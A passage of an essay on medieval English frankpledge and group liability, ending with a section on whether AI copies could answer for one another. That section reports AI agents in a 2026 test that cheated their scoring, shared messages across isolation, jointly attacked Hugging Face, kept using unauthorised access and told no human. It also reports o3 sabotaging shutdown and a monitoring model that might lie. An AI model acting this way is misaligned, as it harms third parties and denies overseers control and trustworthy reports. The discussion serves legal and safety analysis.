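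Most constables also served as chief pledges at another point in their lives. This was true of 46 of the 48 known constables at Horstead, 118 of the 139 at Cratfield and 43 of the 48 at Little Downham. The chief pledges at the leet commonly chose the constable, so a small group of better-off tenants filled the office from its own ranks.

A constable had to produce suspects, as a tithing once had, but he alone was responsible. Thirteenth-century judges had looked for a group to charge when a suspect was missing. At Fordington in Dorset, Elizabeth Stom stole three shillings from a chest, and the constable released her instead of bringing her before the steward. The jury reported him for it in 1572, and he paid fourpence.

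The work could be unpleasant. One Norfolk man, expecting a constable to come and arrest him, rigged a gun to fire when the door opened. In 1632 the jury at Trunch, also in Norfolk, chose William Sishwell as constable, but he persuaded them that he was unfit and paid John Mortes 13s. 4d. to serve instead. Constables also spent much of their time on work that tithings had never done, such as collecting taxes, whipping vagrants and serving warrants for the justices of the peace. Even so, the oath Norfolk constables swore in about 1650 still bound them to enforce the statute of 1285.

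Group liability had meanwhile returned in another form. The Elizabethan poor laws made the ratepayers of each parish share the cost of supporting its poor. In 1631 the constable and the overseer of the poor at Bale in Norfolk whipped John Massingham as a vagrant and took him to Langham, where he had been born. The justices found that he had been an apprentice in Bale and had worked there since, so Bale was responsible for him. The villagers had lied because they feared "some danger of charge". Frankpledge had given neighbours a similar reason to drive out a man who might cost them money.

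Professional police forces replaced most parish constables after the Metropolitan Police Act of 1829 and the County Police Act of 1839. The courts leet kept their formal power to choose constables until 1842, but by then few of them did much other policing.

### The leet without its tithings

When the leaders of Swallowfield, a village then in Wiltshire, met in 1596 to agree on rules for living together, they still thought in terms of tithings. Gibbs points out that their twenty-six articles promised support to officers acting for the tithings, and that they arranged for two of them to attend the leet. None of the articles he discusses made a tithing pay for a missing man, and the word had come to mean a neighbourhood and its public business.

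Most leets had dropped enrolment in tithings along with other royal business. Gibbs finds a lasting fall in cases about the peace, the ale rules and the tithings on four of his five manors, beginning in the 1480s at Cratfield, the 1490s at Fordington, the 1510s at Horstead and the 1550s at Little Downham. Horstead's last case about the price or quality of ale came in 1545, and by then the jurors were reporting that nobody in the village brewed. The joint payments outlived much of this work. At every leet, Cratfield's chief pledges paid 6s. 8d., Little Downham's paid six shillings and Fordington's tithingmen paid five.

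The manor courts remained active. *Governing England through the Manor Courts, 1550-1850* (Waddell 2012) counts 6,529 offences and bylaws from 452 sessions on 113 manors, 77 of them in Yorkshire. The average session dealt with about fourteen. The figures for the first century show what jurors worked on as they gave up the old business of the view of frankpledge.

| Type of business | Share of cases, 1550–99 | Share of cases, 1600–49 |
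|---|---|---|
| Violence and disorder | 8% | 4% |
| Food, drink and other trade | 26% | 6% |
| Newcomers and their lodging | 2% | 5% |
| Fields and livestock | 21% | 25% |
| Roads, drains and fences | 21% | 39% |
| Everything else | 22% | 21% |

The fall in trade cases may be exaggerated, because the sessions come from different manors in each period and one busy court can distort a category. But the move towards roads and drains fits what Gibbs found at Cratfield and Fordington, and it continued. Over the whole three centuries, drains, dikes and ditches alone made up nearly a fifth of the cases in Waddell's sample, while violence and disorder made up about one in thirty.

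None of Waddell's categories is for men outside a tithing. Jurors still tried to control who lived among them by punishing people who took strangers in. At West Tanfield in Yorkshire, William Emerson had to pay ten shillings in 1752 for sheltering "Common Vagabonds". At Riccall, also in Yorkshire, anyone who put up a house on a new site owed 39s. 11d., which kept out poor families who might have lived there. The Yorkshire jurors worried about strangers as the Norwich jurors had in 1288, but they no longer offered strangers a way to become acceptable by enrolling in a tithing.

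Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who wrote a history of English local government in the early twentieth century, described the manor court of 1689 as a "court in ruins". Waddell disagrees, because lists of offences survive in roughly equal numbers from 1600 to 1800 and decline only when the common fields were enclosed. Surviving lists are uncertain evidence of how active a court was, since a careful steward could preserve the papers of one that did little. But some juries in low-lying Yorkshire made twenty or thirty complaints about dikes in one sitting, so they were plainly not meeting out of habit.

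### The hundred's debt to the man who was robbed

Edward I's government introduced a new penalty in 1285 because, according to *The Statute of Winchester*, jurors would rather let crimes against strangers go unpunished than accuse men of their own district, and did not fear their oaths enough to change. The statute made the whole hundred "answerable for the robberies done" and for the damages. If a robbery took place on the boundary between two hundreds, both were liable. The inhabitants had forty days to settle the matter or "answer for the bodies of the offenders".

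This last phrase joined a duty to produce a suspect with a duty to pay for damage. The duty to produce a man arises only after somebody has named him as a suspect and identified his group, which meets the duty by bringing him to court, whether or not he is guilty. The duty to pay arises from the loss itself, even if nobody knows who caused it, and the money goes to the victim. Frankpledge was a duty to produce, and groups that failed paid a fine to the king. Under the new rule, the hundred owed the victim money unless it caught the robbers in time.

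The change gave neighbours less reason to keep quiet. A tithing escaped the fine if it kept a member's name out of the case, but a hundred owed the same sum whether or not the robber was named, and could avoid paying any of it by giving him up. Forty days was also much shorter than the wait for an eyre.

The hundred was too large for this to motivate many individuals, however. Suppose robbers took £10, or 2,400 pence, from a merchant in a hundred of 400 households, so that each household owed 6 pence. A man who raised the chance of catching the robbers by 20 percentage points would save the hundred 480 pence on average, but he would save himself only 1.2 pence. The same effort in the tithing of eleven would have saved him 1.6 pence, because the merchant's loss was thirty times as large as a half-mark fine but was shared among forty times as many people.

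Many people thought the penalty very hard, so Edward suspended it until the following Easter to see whether robberies would stop. To make robberies less likely, the statute also required landowners to clear ditches and undergrowth for two hundred feet on either side of roads between market towns, sparing oaks and other great trees. A lord who failed to do so was answerable for any robbery that took place there.

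Over the next five centuries Parliament adjusted the rule many times. An act of 1585 released the hundred if at least one of the robbers was caught. It also required the victim to raise the alarm quickly and to swear whether he knew who had robbed him, because a man might invent a robbery to collect money from strangers. Athelstan's Londoners had complained of such claims. The same act let justices spread the cost across the hundred, since until then a successful claimant could collect it from one or two inhabitants. In the 1590s Parliament excused the Berkshire hundred of Beynhurst, whose few residents had been paying for robberies by highwaymen in Maidenhead Thicket, on the road west from London. The liability for robbery ended in 1827.

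Other parts of the Statute of Winchester lasted longer. Its chapter on hue and cry appears in Maryland State Archives' *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912), and England repealed the last of the statute on 1 January 1970.

### Riots and the police fund

The Riot Act took effect in 1715, after crowds had attacked the chapels of Protestant dissenters. It let the owner of a church, chapel, house or barn that rioters pulled down claim damages from the inhabitants of the hundred, or of the town if it was large enough to count separately. The act is best known for its proclamation, because twelve or more rioters who stayed for an hour after an official read it to them could be hanged.

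In October 1831 a crowd burned Nottingham Castle because its owner, the Duke of Newcastle, had opposed the bill to reform Parliament. He recovered £21,000 from the hundred of Broxtowe. Ratepayers there owed their share whether or not they, or anyone they knew, had been near the castle, and handing over a rioter would not have reduced what they owed.

After a crowd looted shops in the West End of London in February 1886, Parliament again changed who paid for riot damage. The Riot (Damages) Act of that year compensated owners from the police rate, the local tax that funded the police. It covered buildings and their contents, and the police authority could pay less to an owner who had provoked the rioters or taken poor precautions. During the riots of August 2011, youths burned down a Sony warehouse at Enfield in north London, and the insurers claimed for lost profits and rent as well as for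 the building and its stock. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that the act covered only the physical damage. The Riot Compensation Act, passed that same year, still excluded lost profits, capped each claim at £1 million and kept the bodies that oversee local police forces responsible for paying.

The details mostly count against the view of some writers that these laws are a modern remnant of frankpledge. The view has some force because, under both, people pay for crimes they did not commit because the law expects their community to keep order.

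| Liability | Who paid | How the law chose them | Who received the money | Did producing the offender end the debt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tithing's fine, to 1294 | The other members | The offender belonged to their group | The king | Yes |
| Robbery, 1285–1827 | The hundred | The robbery happened there | The victim | Yes, if in time |
| Riot Act, from 1715 | The hundred or town | The damage happened there | The owner | No |
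| Acts of 1886 and 2016 | The police fund | The damage happened there | The owner or insurer | No |

The members of a tithing could try to control one another, but liability under the riot laws depends only on where the damage happened. A visitor from fifty miles away could join a riot and leave the local ratepayers with the cost. The murder fine and the hundred's liability for robbery also depended on location, and the Riot Act borrowed its procedure from the robbery liability. That liability began nine years before the regular eyres stopped, so the two systems overlapped, and Edward's ministers did not design one to replace the other.

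The closest early parallel to the modern riot acts is the compensation fund of the tenth-century London peace-guild. The acts therefore continue an English practice of making districts pay. Frankpledge was one example of that practice, but none of the statutes derives directly from it.

### Tithings in the colonies

Massachusetts copied the tithing's size and its officer. In the 1670s the colony's legislature told the selectmen, who managed each town's affairs, to appoint tithingmen, each of whom was to inspect ten or twelve neighbouring families. He looked for unlicensed drinking, Sabbath-breaking, and children and servants who defied the head of the household, and he reported what he found to a magistrate. This was much like the work of a chief pledge at a view, but the tithingman watched whole families, including the women whom frankpledge had ignored. The families also had no duty to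 watch one another and did not have to pay if one of them offended or ran away. The office later shrank to keeping order in the meeting house on Sundays, where the tithingman might wake sleepers with a staff. Some towns went on choosing tithingmen into the nineteenth century.

James Oglethorpe used tithings in his plan for Savannah, which he laid out in 1733 for the trustees of the new colony of Georgia. Each ward had four tithings of ten house lots, arranged around an open square. Each tithing had a tithingman and each ward a constable. The ten householders took turns with other tithings to guard the settlement, which was close to Spanish Florida and had no professional garrison. Oglethorpe's model was closer to the watch of 1285 than to frankpledge, because if a man disappeared, his neighbours had to serve an extra turn on guard but were not fined. The trustees' system of local officers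 ended when they gave up the colony to the Crown in 1752, but Savannah kept adding wards on Oglethorpe's pattern until the 1850s, and the blocks of house lots are still called tithings.

Granville Sharp, a leading English opponent of slavery, wanted to revive the mutual pledge as well as the groups of ten. He believed the legend that Alfred had invented frankpledge, and he connected frankpledge with the rulers of tens and hundreds whom Moses appoints in the Book of Exodus. In 1786 he drew up regulations for a free settlement in Sierra Leone for poor Black Londoners. Householders were to form tithings and hundreds under elected heads, stand as pledges for one another, and share guard duty and public labour. Sharp left out the royal judges and sheriffs who had made the medieval system work, because he thought free people could govern themselves this way without a lord or a sheriff.

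About four hundred settlers landed in May 1787, at the start of the rains. Disease killed many of them within months, and others left to find work, some of them with slave traders. A local ruler burned the settlement in December 1789, after a quarrel in which the settlers had little part. Fines would have been pointless with so many settlers dead or gone, and two and a half years in those conditions was too short a trial to show whether the pledges would have held.

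Elected heads of tithings reappeared in Freetown, which more than a thousand Black settlers from Nova Scotia founded in 1792 under a London company. Most of them had escaped slavery by joining the British during the American war. Their householders, who at first included women, elected a tithingman for every ten households, and the tithingmen elected a "hundredor" for every ten of themselves. Unlike a medieval chief pledge, who answered to the king for the ten men in his charge, a Freetown tithingman answered to the households that chose him. The tithingmen and hundredors settled small disputes and soon began to speak for the settlers against the company, especially over its demand for rent on their land. In September 1800 some of the hundredors issued their own code of laws. The company put down the rising that followed with the help of newly arrived soldiers and Maroons (people from communities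 of escaped slaves in Jamaica), and a new royal charter ended the elections.

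## Could copies of one mind answer for each other as a tithing did?

The members of every tithing, from Chalgrove to Freetown, were neighbours with different parents and different tempers, and the law relied on them living close enough to watch one another. Some writers on artificial minds have considered a group of almost the opposite kind, whose members may never meet but all began as the same mind. Here, a lineage means all the copies that descend from one original. The original could be an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a program that its owner can run many times at once, or it might one day be an emulation, a working simulation of a particular person's brain.

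### Proposals since 2002

Sandberg (2002) suggested a new legal category, the "copyhood", in *Re: The nature of obligation*, a message to an internet discussion list. Everybody alive today would belong to a copyhood of one. Making a copy would create something like a company, which the copies would own jointly while each kept the usual rights of an individual. If one copy died in debt, the debt would pass to the copyhood.

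Sandberg was less certain about crime. He saw no need for a special rule if two copies broke the law together. If some members committed a crime without the others' knowledge or agreement, he thought the logical answer was probably to hold the whole copyhood responsible, like the owners of a company. He saw a limit to this, because the law does not treat a killing by an employee as a killing by the company. His message ends with an imagined courtroom confession by a copy who lied to protect copy 03, after copies 05 and 17 threatened to blame it too.

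Robin Hanson, an American economist, imagined an economy of emulated workers in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He expected the copies of one person to form "clans" whose members trusted each other more than they trusted outsiders. A clan would also share a reputation, so employers could punish the whole clan for one member's theft without going to court. In separate essays on criminal law, Hanson has argued that every ordinary person should have a "voucher", a private backer who pays the fine if a court convicts that person. The two would agree beforehand on terms, such as how closely the backer could watch the client.

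Hanson's backer resembles the surety that King Edgar required every man to find, except that the backer would charge for the risk. Some copies might be so untrustworthy that nobody would back them at any price, and the law would have to decide what to do with them. Edgar's scheme had the same problem, and Æthelred II ordered the death of distrusted men who had no surety.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively makes a moral argument, as one of many propositions for discussion, that related copies of an AI "may have shared collective rights and responsibilities". Courts already punish people for what they did years earlier, even if they have changed a great deal since, and two copies of an AI may be more alike than a man of sixty and the same man at twenty.

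Their argument works better for some copies than for others. Suppose a mind copies itself on Monday, one of the two steals something on Tuesday, and the thief copies itself on Wednesday. The Wednesday copy remembers the theft, much as an older man remembers his own youth, but the honest copy from Monday does not, because it separated from the thief before the theft. Punishing the honest copy is more like punishing a woman for something her twin did after they had both left home.

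The most detailed legal proposal is *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher. It begins with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and calls on models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because his home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. According to the records, a copy of Claude with an unfamiliar build number approved the connection. Nobody admits to running that copy, and some of the smaller programs involved no longer exist.

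Arbel and colleagues separate two questions that such a case raises. "Thin" identity means tying an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity means working out which AI programs together make up one agent with stable and coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. The thirteenth-century coroner asked a thin question when he wanted to know which tithing or household a fugitive came from. He did not need the thick one, because he could see how many men there were.

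Their solution to both is the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI could act for it only with a secure digital certificate, so each action could be traced to one A-corp and its registered owners. The A-corp would pay for any harm it caused from its own funds, so its AI managers would have reason to give the certificate only to programs that shared their goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and computing power.

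Sandberg does not mention frankpledge, and the others argue from insurance, personal identity and company law. The comparison with tithings is this report's own inference from the English record.

### Producing the offender

A tithing met its duty by bringing one man to court. He had only one body, so the judges could try and hang him, and he could not commit robberies elsewhere while he was in court.

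A copy might have stopped running long before anyone noticed the harm, like the smaller programs in the story about the router. Its owner might be able to restore it, but a court would have to decide from which moment. If the court chose a moment before the offence, the restored copy would not yet have done anything wrong and could not give evidence about it. A copy restored from a later moment might remember everything, but a hundred others could carry on working while it stood trial.

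To get anything like the medieval result, a court would have to require owners to keep saved states and records of what each copy did, and punish owners who failed to do so. This duty would be closer to a village's duty to leave a corpse alone until the coroner had seen it than to a tithing's duty to produce an accused member.

When the men of a medieval group handed over a thief, they also lost a neighbour, perhaps a relative, and the thief lost his life. Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show how such losses can fail to deter. In one version, Betty does not care about Anna, so punishing Anna for Betty's crime has no effect on Betty. In the other, each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, so Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and go to prison while Betty carries on, or give Betty all her money so that no victim can claim it. The law can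 deter the second pair only by punishing both.

The second pair of twins have one aim between them, so they are in effect a single offender, and punishing both penalises whoever did the harm. This resembles frankpledge, but the king fined the other nine men in a tithing, who took no part in the offence, because they had a chance of catching the tenth. If the copies in a lineage act as one, it makes sense to fine them together but not to expect them to catch each other. If they have separate aims, they might catch each other, but a fine on all of them will mostly fall on copies that did nothing wrong.

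A copy could also run away by moving to computers that its owner does not control. The nearest equivalent to outlawry would be to stop anyone from running it. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI without computing power cannot do anything, and Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including private machines. Henry II dealt with a similar problem by making hosts answer for guests who stayed too long. A rule that made data centres answer for the programs they ran would work much the same way.

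Such a rule would be weaker if copies could operate where it didn't apply. A thirteenth-century labourer could look for work in the next county, and some counties had no tithings. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a group of AIs with a common goal could spread across several countries, leaving any single state with little power over it.

### Knowing what the others have done

Neighbours knew one another by watching, as the Norwich jurors had watched Henry de Caumbys and his unexplained clothes. Two copies of one mind that separated on Monday know each other's habits, skills and weaknesses because they share them, but neither knows what the other did on Tuesday. A copy could say with some confidence that it would never take a bribe, or that it might under pressure, without knowing whether another copy had taken one last week.

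Jurors at a view of frankpledge had to report what people had done, so they needed the kind of knowledge neighbours have. A copy's knowledge of another copy's dispositions would not have been enough, because courts have little use for a witness who says that the accused is the sort of person who might have done it. Henry II's courts did give weight to a man's bad reputation, but a copy that inferred another's bad character from the dispositions they share would also be admitting its own.

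The law could make copies more like neighbours by letting them read one another's records, but this would be awkward if they worked for different people. One might be handling a hospital's patients and another the accounts of the hospital's insurer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that could examine a private computer in full, report whether a crime was taking place, and then erase its memory of everything else, which a chief pledge could not do.

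Even full access to the records would not settle what a copy was trying to do. Arbel and colleagues note that two instances of a model can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. Researchers can read every number in a model without understanding what most of them mean.

### Joining and leaving

Enrolling boys one at a time as they turned twelve was slow, but so was the growth of a village.

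A user can create seventeen copies by tapping "Yes" on a phone. Kimi K2.5's makers say the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task. A view held every six months would miss nearly all of these. Sandberg avoids this problem by having copying itself create the copyhood, so that no copy is ever outside it, but somebody would still have to find out that the copying had happened.

Fast copying would also make each copy's share of a fine very small. Half a mark divided among a thousand copies would be less than a tenth of a penny each. The incentive to stop an offender was already weak when the share was 8 pence, and it would almost disappear if each copy cared only about its own share. A court could instead charge a fixed sum for every copy, so that a larger lineage paid more. This would discourage a lineage from making copies it did not trust, but it would also give the lineage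 a reason to hide the copies it made.

The A-corp deals with hidden copies more neatly. A copy without the certificate cannot sign a contract or spend the company's money, so it has a reason to join. Cnut did the same when he denied a free man's rights to anyone outside a tithing. The certificate would not stop a copy that wanted neither contracts nor money, or one that meant to steal the money.

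Sandberg would allow a copy to leave its copyhood, as a couple can divorce. The copy would first settle its debts, then take its share of the common assets. Under *Bracton*, a man could not leave a tithing at will, and the reason applies more strongly to copies. A copy that planned a fraud could pay its debts, leave, and commit the fraud the next day, and nobody else would owe anything. The lineage might even arrange this by sending out a member with no assets to take the risk for the rest. Sandberg's rule covers only existing debts, so the law would also need to make the copyhood answer for a copy for some time after it left.

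It is also unclear when a copy stops being a copy. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaced its planks one by one until none of the originals were left. An AI agent may start as a particular model, then receive new training and instructions and accumulate months of its own records. A man, by contrast, belonged to his tithing as long as he lived there, however much he changed.

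### Owners who answer for their copies

An owner and its AI instances are more like a medieval master and his household, or mainpast, than a tithing. A master fed and clothed the people he answered for, and an owner pays for the computing power its instances need to run. Neither arrangement requires the members of the household to know, like or resemble one another.

The router case shows how much depends on the choice of group. The table applies four possible rules to the unidentified copy of Claude.

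| Rule | Who would answer for the unidentified copy |
|---|---|
| Lineage | Every running copy of that version of Claude, whoever was using it |
| Household, as in mainpast | The person or company that was running that copy |
| Territorial tithing | All the programs working on the same job, whatever model they came from |
| A-corp | The A-corp whose certificate the copy used, and in some cases its owner |

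The first rule would cover copies that were writing essays for schoolchildren in another country. It would make sense only if those copies could have known about the router or if all the copies had the same fault. The second covers someone who chose to run the copy and could have switched it off, but it fails when nobody admits to running it. The fourth fails when the copy used no certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and discuss how the law could require it.

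An owner's liability could follow the strict general rule for medieval masters, or the narrower Herefordshire rule, under which a master paid only if he took the offender back after the crime. Arbel and colleagues take a third position, that the human owner might be responsible if he could reasonably have prevented the harm. An owner who restarted an agent after learning that it had stolen would be liable under all three rules, while one whose agent stole without warning would be liable only under the general medieval rule.

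The strict rule spares victims from having to prove what the owner knew. But Arbel and colleagues argue that even strict liability for owners is not enough. An owner may be dead, abroad or without money, and even a careful one cannot check every decision an agent makes, because the checking would cost more than the agent was worth. Arbel and colleagues compare the owner to Wal-Mart when an employee goes on a killing spree. The company should pay if a manager ordered the killing or if better supervision could easily have prevented it, but nobody thinks the law should ignore the employee.

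Medieval law also punished servants themselves, and one who killed could hang. An A-corp, with an AI manager passing limited powers to the programs below it, would resemble *Bracton*'s castle household, in which the earl answered for his baker and the baker for his boy. But the baker could lose his job, his wages and his reputation, and whether an AI manager has anything comparable to lose is one of the harder questions about the scheme.

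### When all the copies have the same fault

Frankpledge was based on the assumption that when one man committed a crime, most of his companions had not. Suppose that each of ten members has a 2 per cent chance of committing an offence in a given year, independently of the others. If one of them offends, the chance that none of the other nine has is 0.98 to the ninth power, or about 83 per cent.

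Now suppose the ten are copies. They still offend separately at the same rate, but they also share a flaw that makes all ten offend in about one year in fifty. Half of all offences now come from the flaw, and in those cases the other nine have offended too. In the other half, all nine are innocent 83 per cent of the time, as before. Overall, all nine are innocent in about 42 per cent of cases.

| | Separate offences only | Separate offences and a common flaw |
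|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given member offends in a year | 2% | About 4% |
| After one offence, chance that the other nine are all innocent | 83% | 42% |
| After one offence, average number of other offenders | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of a fine on the nine that falls on innocent members | 98% | 49% |

The exact figure depends on whether the flaw adds to the copies' separate offences or replaces some of them. If it replaced half of them, so that each copy still offended in 2 per cent of years, all nine would be innocent about 46 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured such rates for copies under a legal duty to watch each other. But any flaw the copies share would move the figure in the same direction.

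The shared flaw makes group punishment fairer but group policing less effective. In the tithing, 98 per cent of the fine falls on people who did nothing, which is why frankpledge looks unjust to modern readers. Among the copies, about half of it falls on offenders. But group policing needs somebody honest who is close enough to act, and in half of the cases involving copies there is nobody like that. The village of Meon kept quiet about one man it probably believed innocent, whereas a lineage with a common flaw would keep quiet because every member had done the same thing.

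Outsiders can also exploit a flaw that copies share. A man who bribed one member of a tithing still had to find out what the other nine would accept. Bostrom and Shulman point out that anyone with an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it until they found its weaknesses, then use the same attack on every other copy.

A court could therefore infer a good deal from one offence about the copies that had not been caught. Learning that one member has offended leaves the chance that another has at 2 per cent in the first column of the table, but raises it from about 4 per cent to 51 per cent in the second. The sensible response would be to stop and examine all the copies, as a manufacturer recalls a car model after one set of brakes fails. Copies could be recalled even if they had done nothing wrong, and the manufacturer is the party who can repair them.

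### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The best evidence so far of many copies misbehaving together comes from a test that the AI company OpenAI ran in July 2026. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) problems that measured their hacking skills. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

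For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that faults in the test had left many of the agents with tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. These agents looked for ways to cheat the automated scoring, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked.

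The overall figure of 700 out of 1,200 agents joining the attack makes holding back look more common than it was. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90 per cent of these joined quickly, though some perhaps only briefly, and at most about 50 stayed out. Many of the other 450 or so that did not join had probably stopped running before the attack started.

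The investigators report that one reluctant agent decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another refused to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using access it had no right to. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a stranger for access to his data because it considered this manipulation, and the other agent dropped the plan. The agent that vetoed the plan had played a leading part in the hacking.

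None of the agents told a human. A search of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some decided it was not their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and others told the rest of the group instead. In medieval terms, the agent that refused to join had committed no offence itself but had not raised the hue.

These agents were close to being a lineage. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary published under the same title, attributes most of the activity to a single unreleased model and roughly 5 per cent to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that made only copies of the same model answer for each other would have left out the second model, although its copies used the same message board and joined the same attack. A rule like that of the village tithings of southern England would have covered both, because those tithings enrolled whoever lived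 in the village.

The copies certainly shared an inclination to cheat when they could not win honestly, but they also influenced one another, so the 90 per cent is not proof of a common flaw like the one in the worked example. The proportion taking part rose rapidly from about 20 per cent after one agent announced a breakthrough. One agent that knew the attack was outside its instructions reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Retraining the model would deal with the shared inclination, and keeping the copies apart would reduce their influence on one another.

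The group was also unusual because the agents that found the message board usually had impossible tasks, and so had the most reason to look for help. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used it. The 90 per cent rate therefore applies to agents that were under pressure and in touch with each other, and it may be far higher than the model's rate in ordinary use.

Frankpledge relied on the assumption that people would behave better if their neighbours knew what they were doing. OpenAI had tried to keep these agents isolated, and the trouble started when they began sharing information, which spread the attack. Any scheme that let copies read each other's records to keep watch would also give them a way to plan together. An overseer could reduce the risk by letting copies read one another's records but not reply, although a copy could still leave messages for the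 others in its own record.

No rule made the agents answer for each other, so the case does not test group liability. A thirteenth-century villager who saw a killing knew whom to tell and what might happen if he kept quiet. The agents had no duty to report, and some of them could see no one to report to.

### What a member stands to lose

When fining a tithing worked, it was because its members cared about their own money. The same self-interest made them reluctant to spend three days searching for the benefit of the rest. Wijk and colleagues looked for signs that agents in the July incident were likewise leaving the common work to others, and did not notice any. Agents shared their findings with others working on different tasks, and some passed on their notes when their own runs were about to end.

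Some agents went further and took part in experiments that could ruin their own chance of completing their task. One had plenty of computing budget left and hesitated to give it up. After others urged it to go ahead, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours, but agreed when a third agent reminded it of the promise and of the hundreds it could help.

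According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, found this focus on the group one of the most striking aspects of the investigators' findings. It is less striking given how little the agents thought they were giving up. Both of the reluctant ones believed the scoring system would fail them anyway, because they had already seen an answer they should have worked out for themselves. A villager with nothing to lose might have been generous too, and these two agents still hesitated.

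Still, the behaviour fits a problem Bostrom and Shulman foresaw. Criminal law relies on individuals fearing punishment, but minds that would willingly sacrifice themselves for a collective goal would not fear it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might then have to act against the group's goals or against whoever created the group. Deleting the copy that committed the crime would accomplish little if the others continued its work.

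Whether copies care about each other's fate depends partly on whether their goals are indexical, meaning that a goal counts only when the agent itself achieves it. Arbel and colleagues give the example of wanting to climb Mount Kilimanjaro, which a friend's success does not satisfy. Copies with indexical goals would be rivals or strangers, and might well report one another to save themselves. Copies with a non-indexical goal, such as wanting a certain disease to disappear, would not mind which of them succeeded.

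There is a little experimental evidence on how current models behave. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models working on a task that a computer was about to shut down. In its first tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, the models that had already been resisting resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend a kind of self-interested concern to their copies.

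That reading is plausible, but the phrase "you will never run again" might have increased resistance just by making the shutdown sound more serious. Caring whether other copies exist is also different from caring what penalties they suffer.

The A-corp is an attempt to give AI agents something to lose, whatever their goals are. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, and a company that pays damages has less of both. A fine would probably deter even self-sacrificing agents, since it would hurt their common project and not just the member that offended. Unlike a chief pledge, the managers also control the common property and can refuse to work with an agent they do not trust.

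But an A-corp with no money would be in the position of Athelstan's landless man. The threat of damages would do little to deter a small company from causing a large harm. The modern equivalent of finding him a lord would be to require each A-corp to hold a minimum sum or insurance, or to make its owner pay any damages it could not. Making the owner pay would bring back much of the strict liability that mainpast imposed.

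### Could copies catch each other better than neighbours?

Defenders of liability among copies can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a copy can predict the others by examining itself, whereas the men of a tithing had to guess what a neighbour might do. If a copy notices that it is tempted to cheat whenever a task looks impossible, it has evidence that the other copies are too. It may also recognise excuses and tricks that an outsider would miss. Bostrom and Shulman note that copying some kinds of AI would produce a population with identical motives and a lot of data for predicting what its members will do. An overseer could also put a fresh copy in the same situation and watch it, which no sheriff could do with a villager.

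The reply is probably right about prediction. If more than nine out of ten agents in a certain position join an attack, the next one will probably join too. But an overseer can use that knowledge as well as the copies can, without fining anybody. It also doesn't show a court whether a particular copy refused. Most of the agents in July had begun from the same model, yet one judged the attack malicious while hundreds of others went ahead.

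Detecting misconduct does not seem to have been the main difficulty in July either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often stated in their reasoning that they, or others, were doing something nobody had intended, and they could all read the same messages. They knew more about one another's misconduct than most tithings did, but they lacked a reason to act on it, though the villagers of Meon kept quiet even under threat of an amercement.

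The investigation also tested, on a small scale, whether AI systems can police one another. The three investigators had too many long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind roughly 5 per cent of the activity they were investigating. According to Mother Jones, they judged that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, but they found the agents unreliable at this kind of work. They did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had.

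Greenblatt said he had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but he did not expect that to hold for future systems. Many of the investigators' findings about motives came from the AI's own sorting of the transcripts. For example, it classed 97 out of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as interested in the scoring system and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

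The *Leges Edwardi* dealt with a similar difficulty by making a tithing find most of its oath-swearers among its neighbours. A court could likewise refuse to accept a lineage's word about its own members and ask models from other developers to review the records. This would help if only one model had the flaw, but much less if developers had trained their models on similar material and in similar ways, since the reviewers might then share it. The swearers from neighbouring tithings were also outsiders to the quarrel with their own reputations to protect, but in July the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had worked alongside those of the other model on the same attack.
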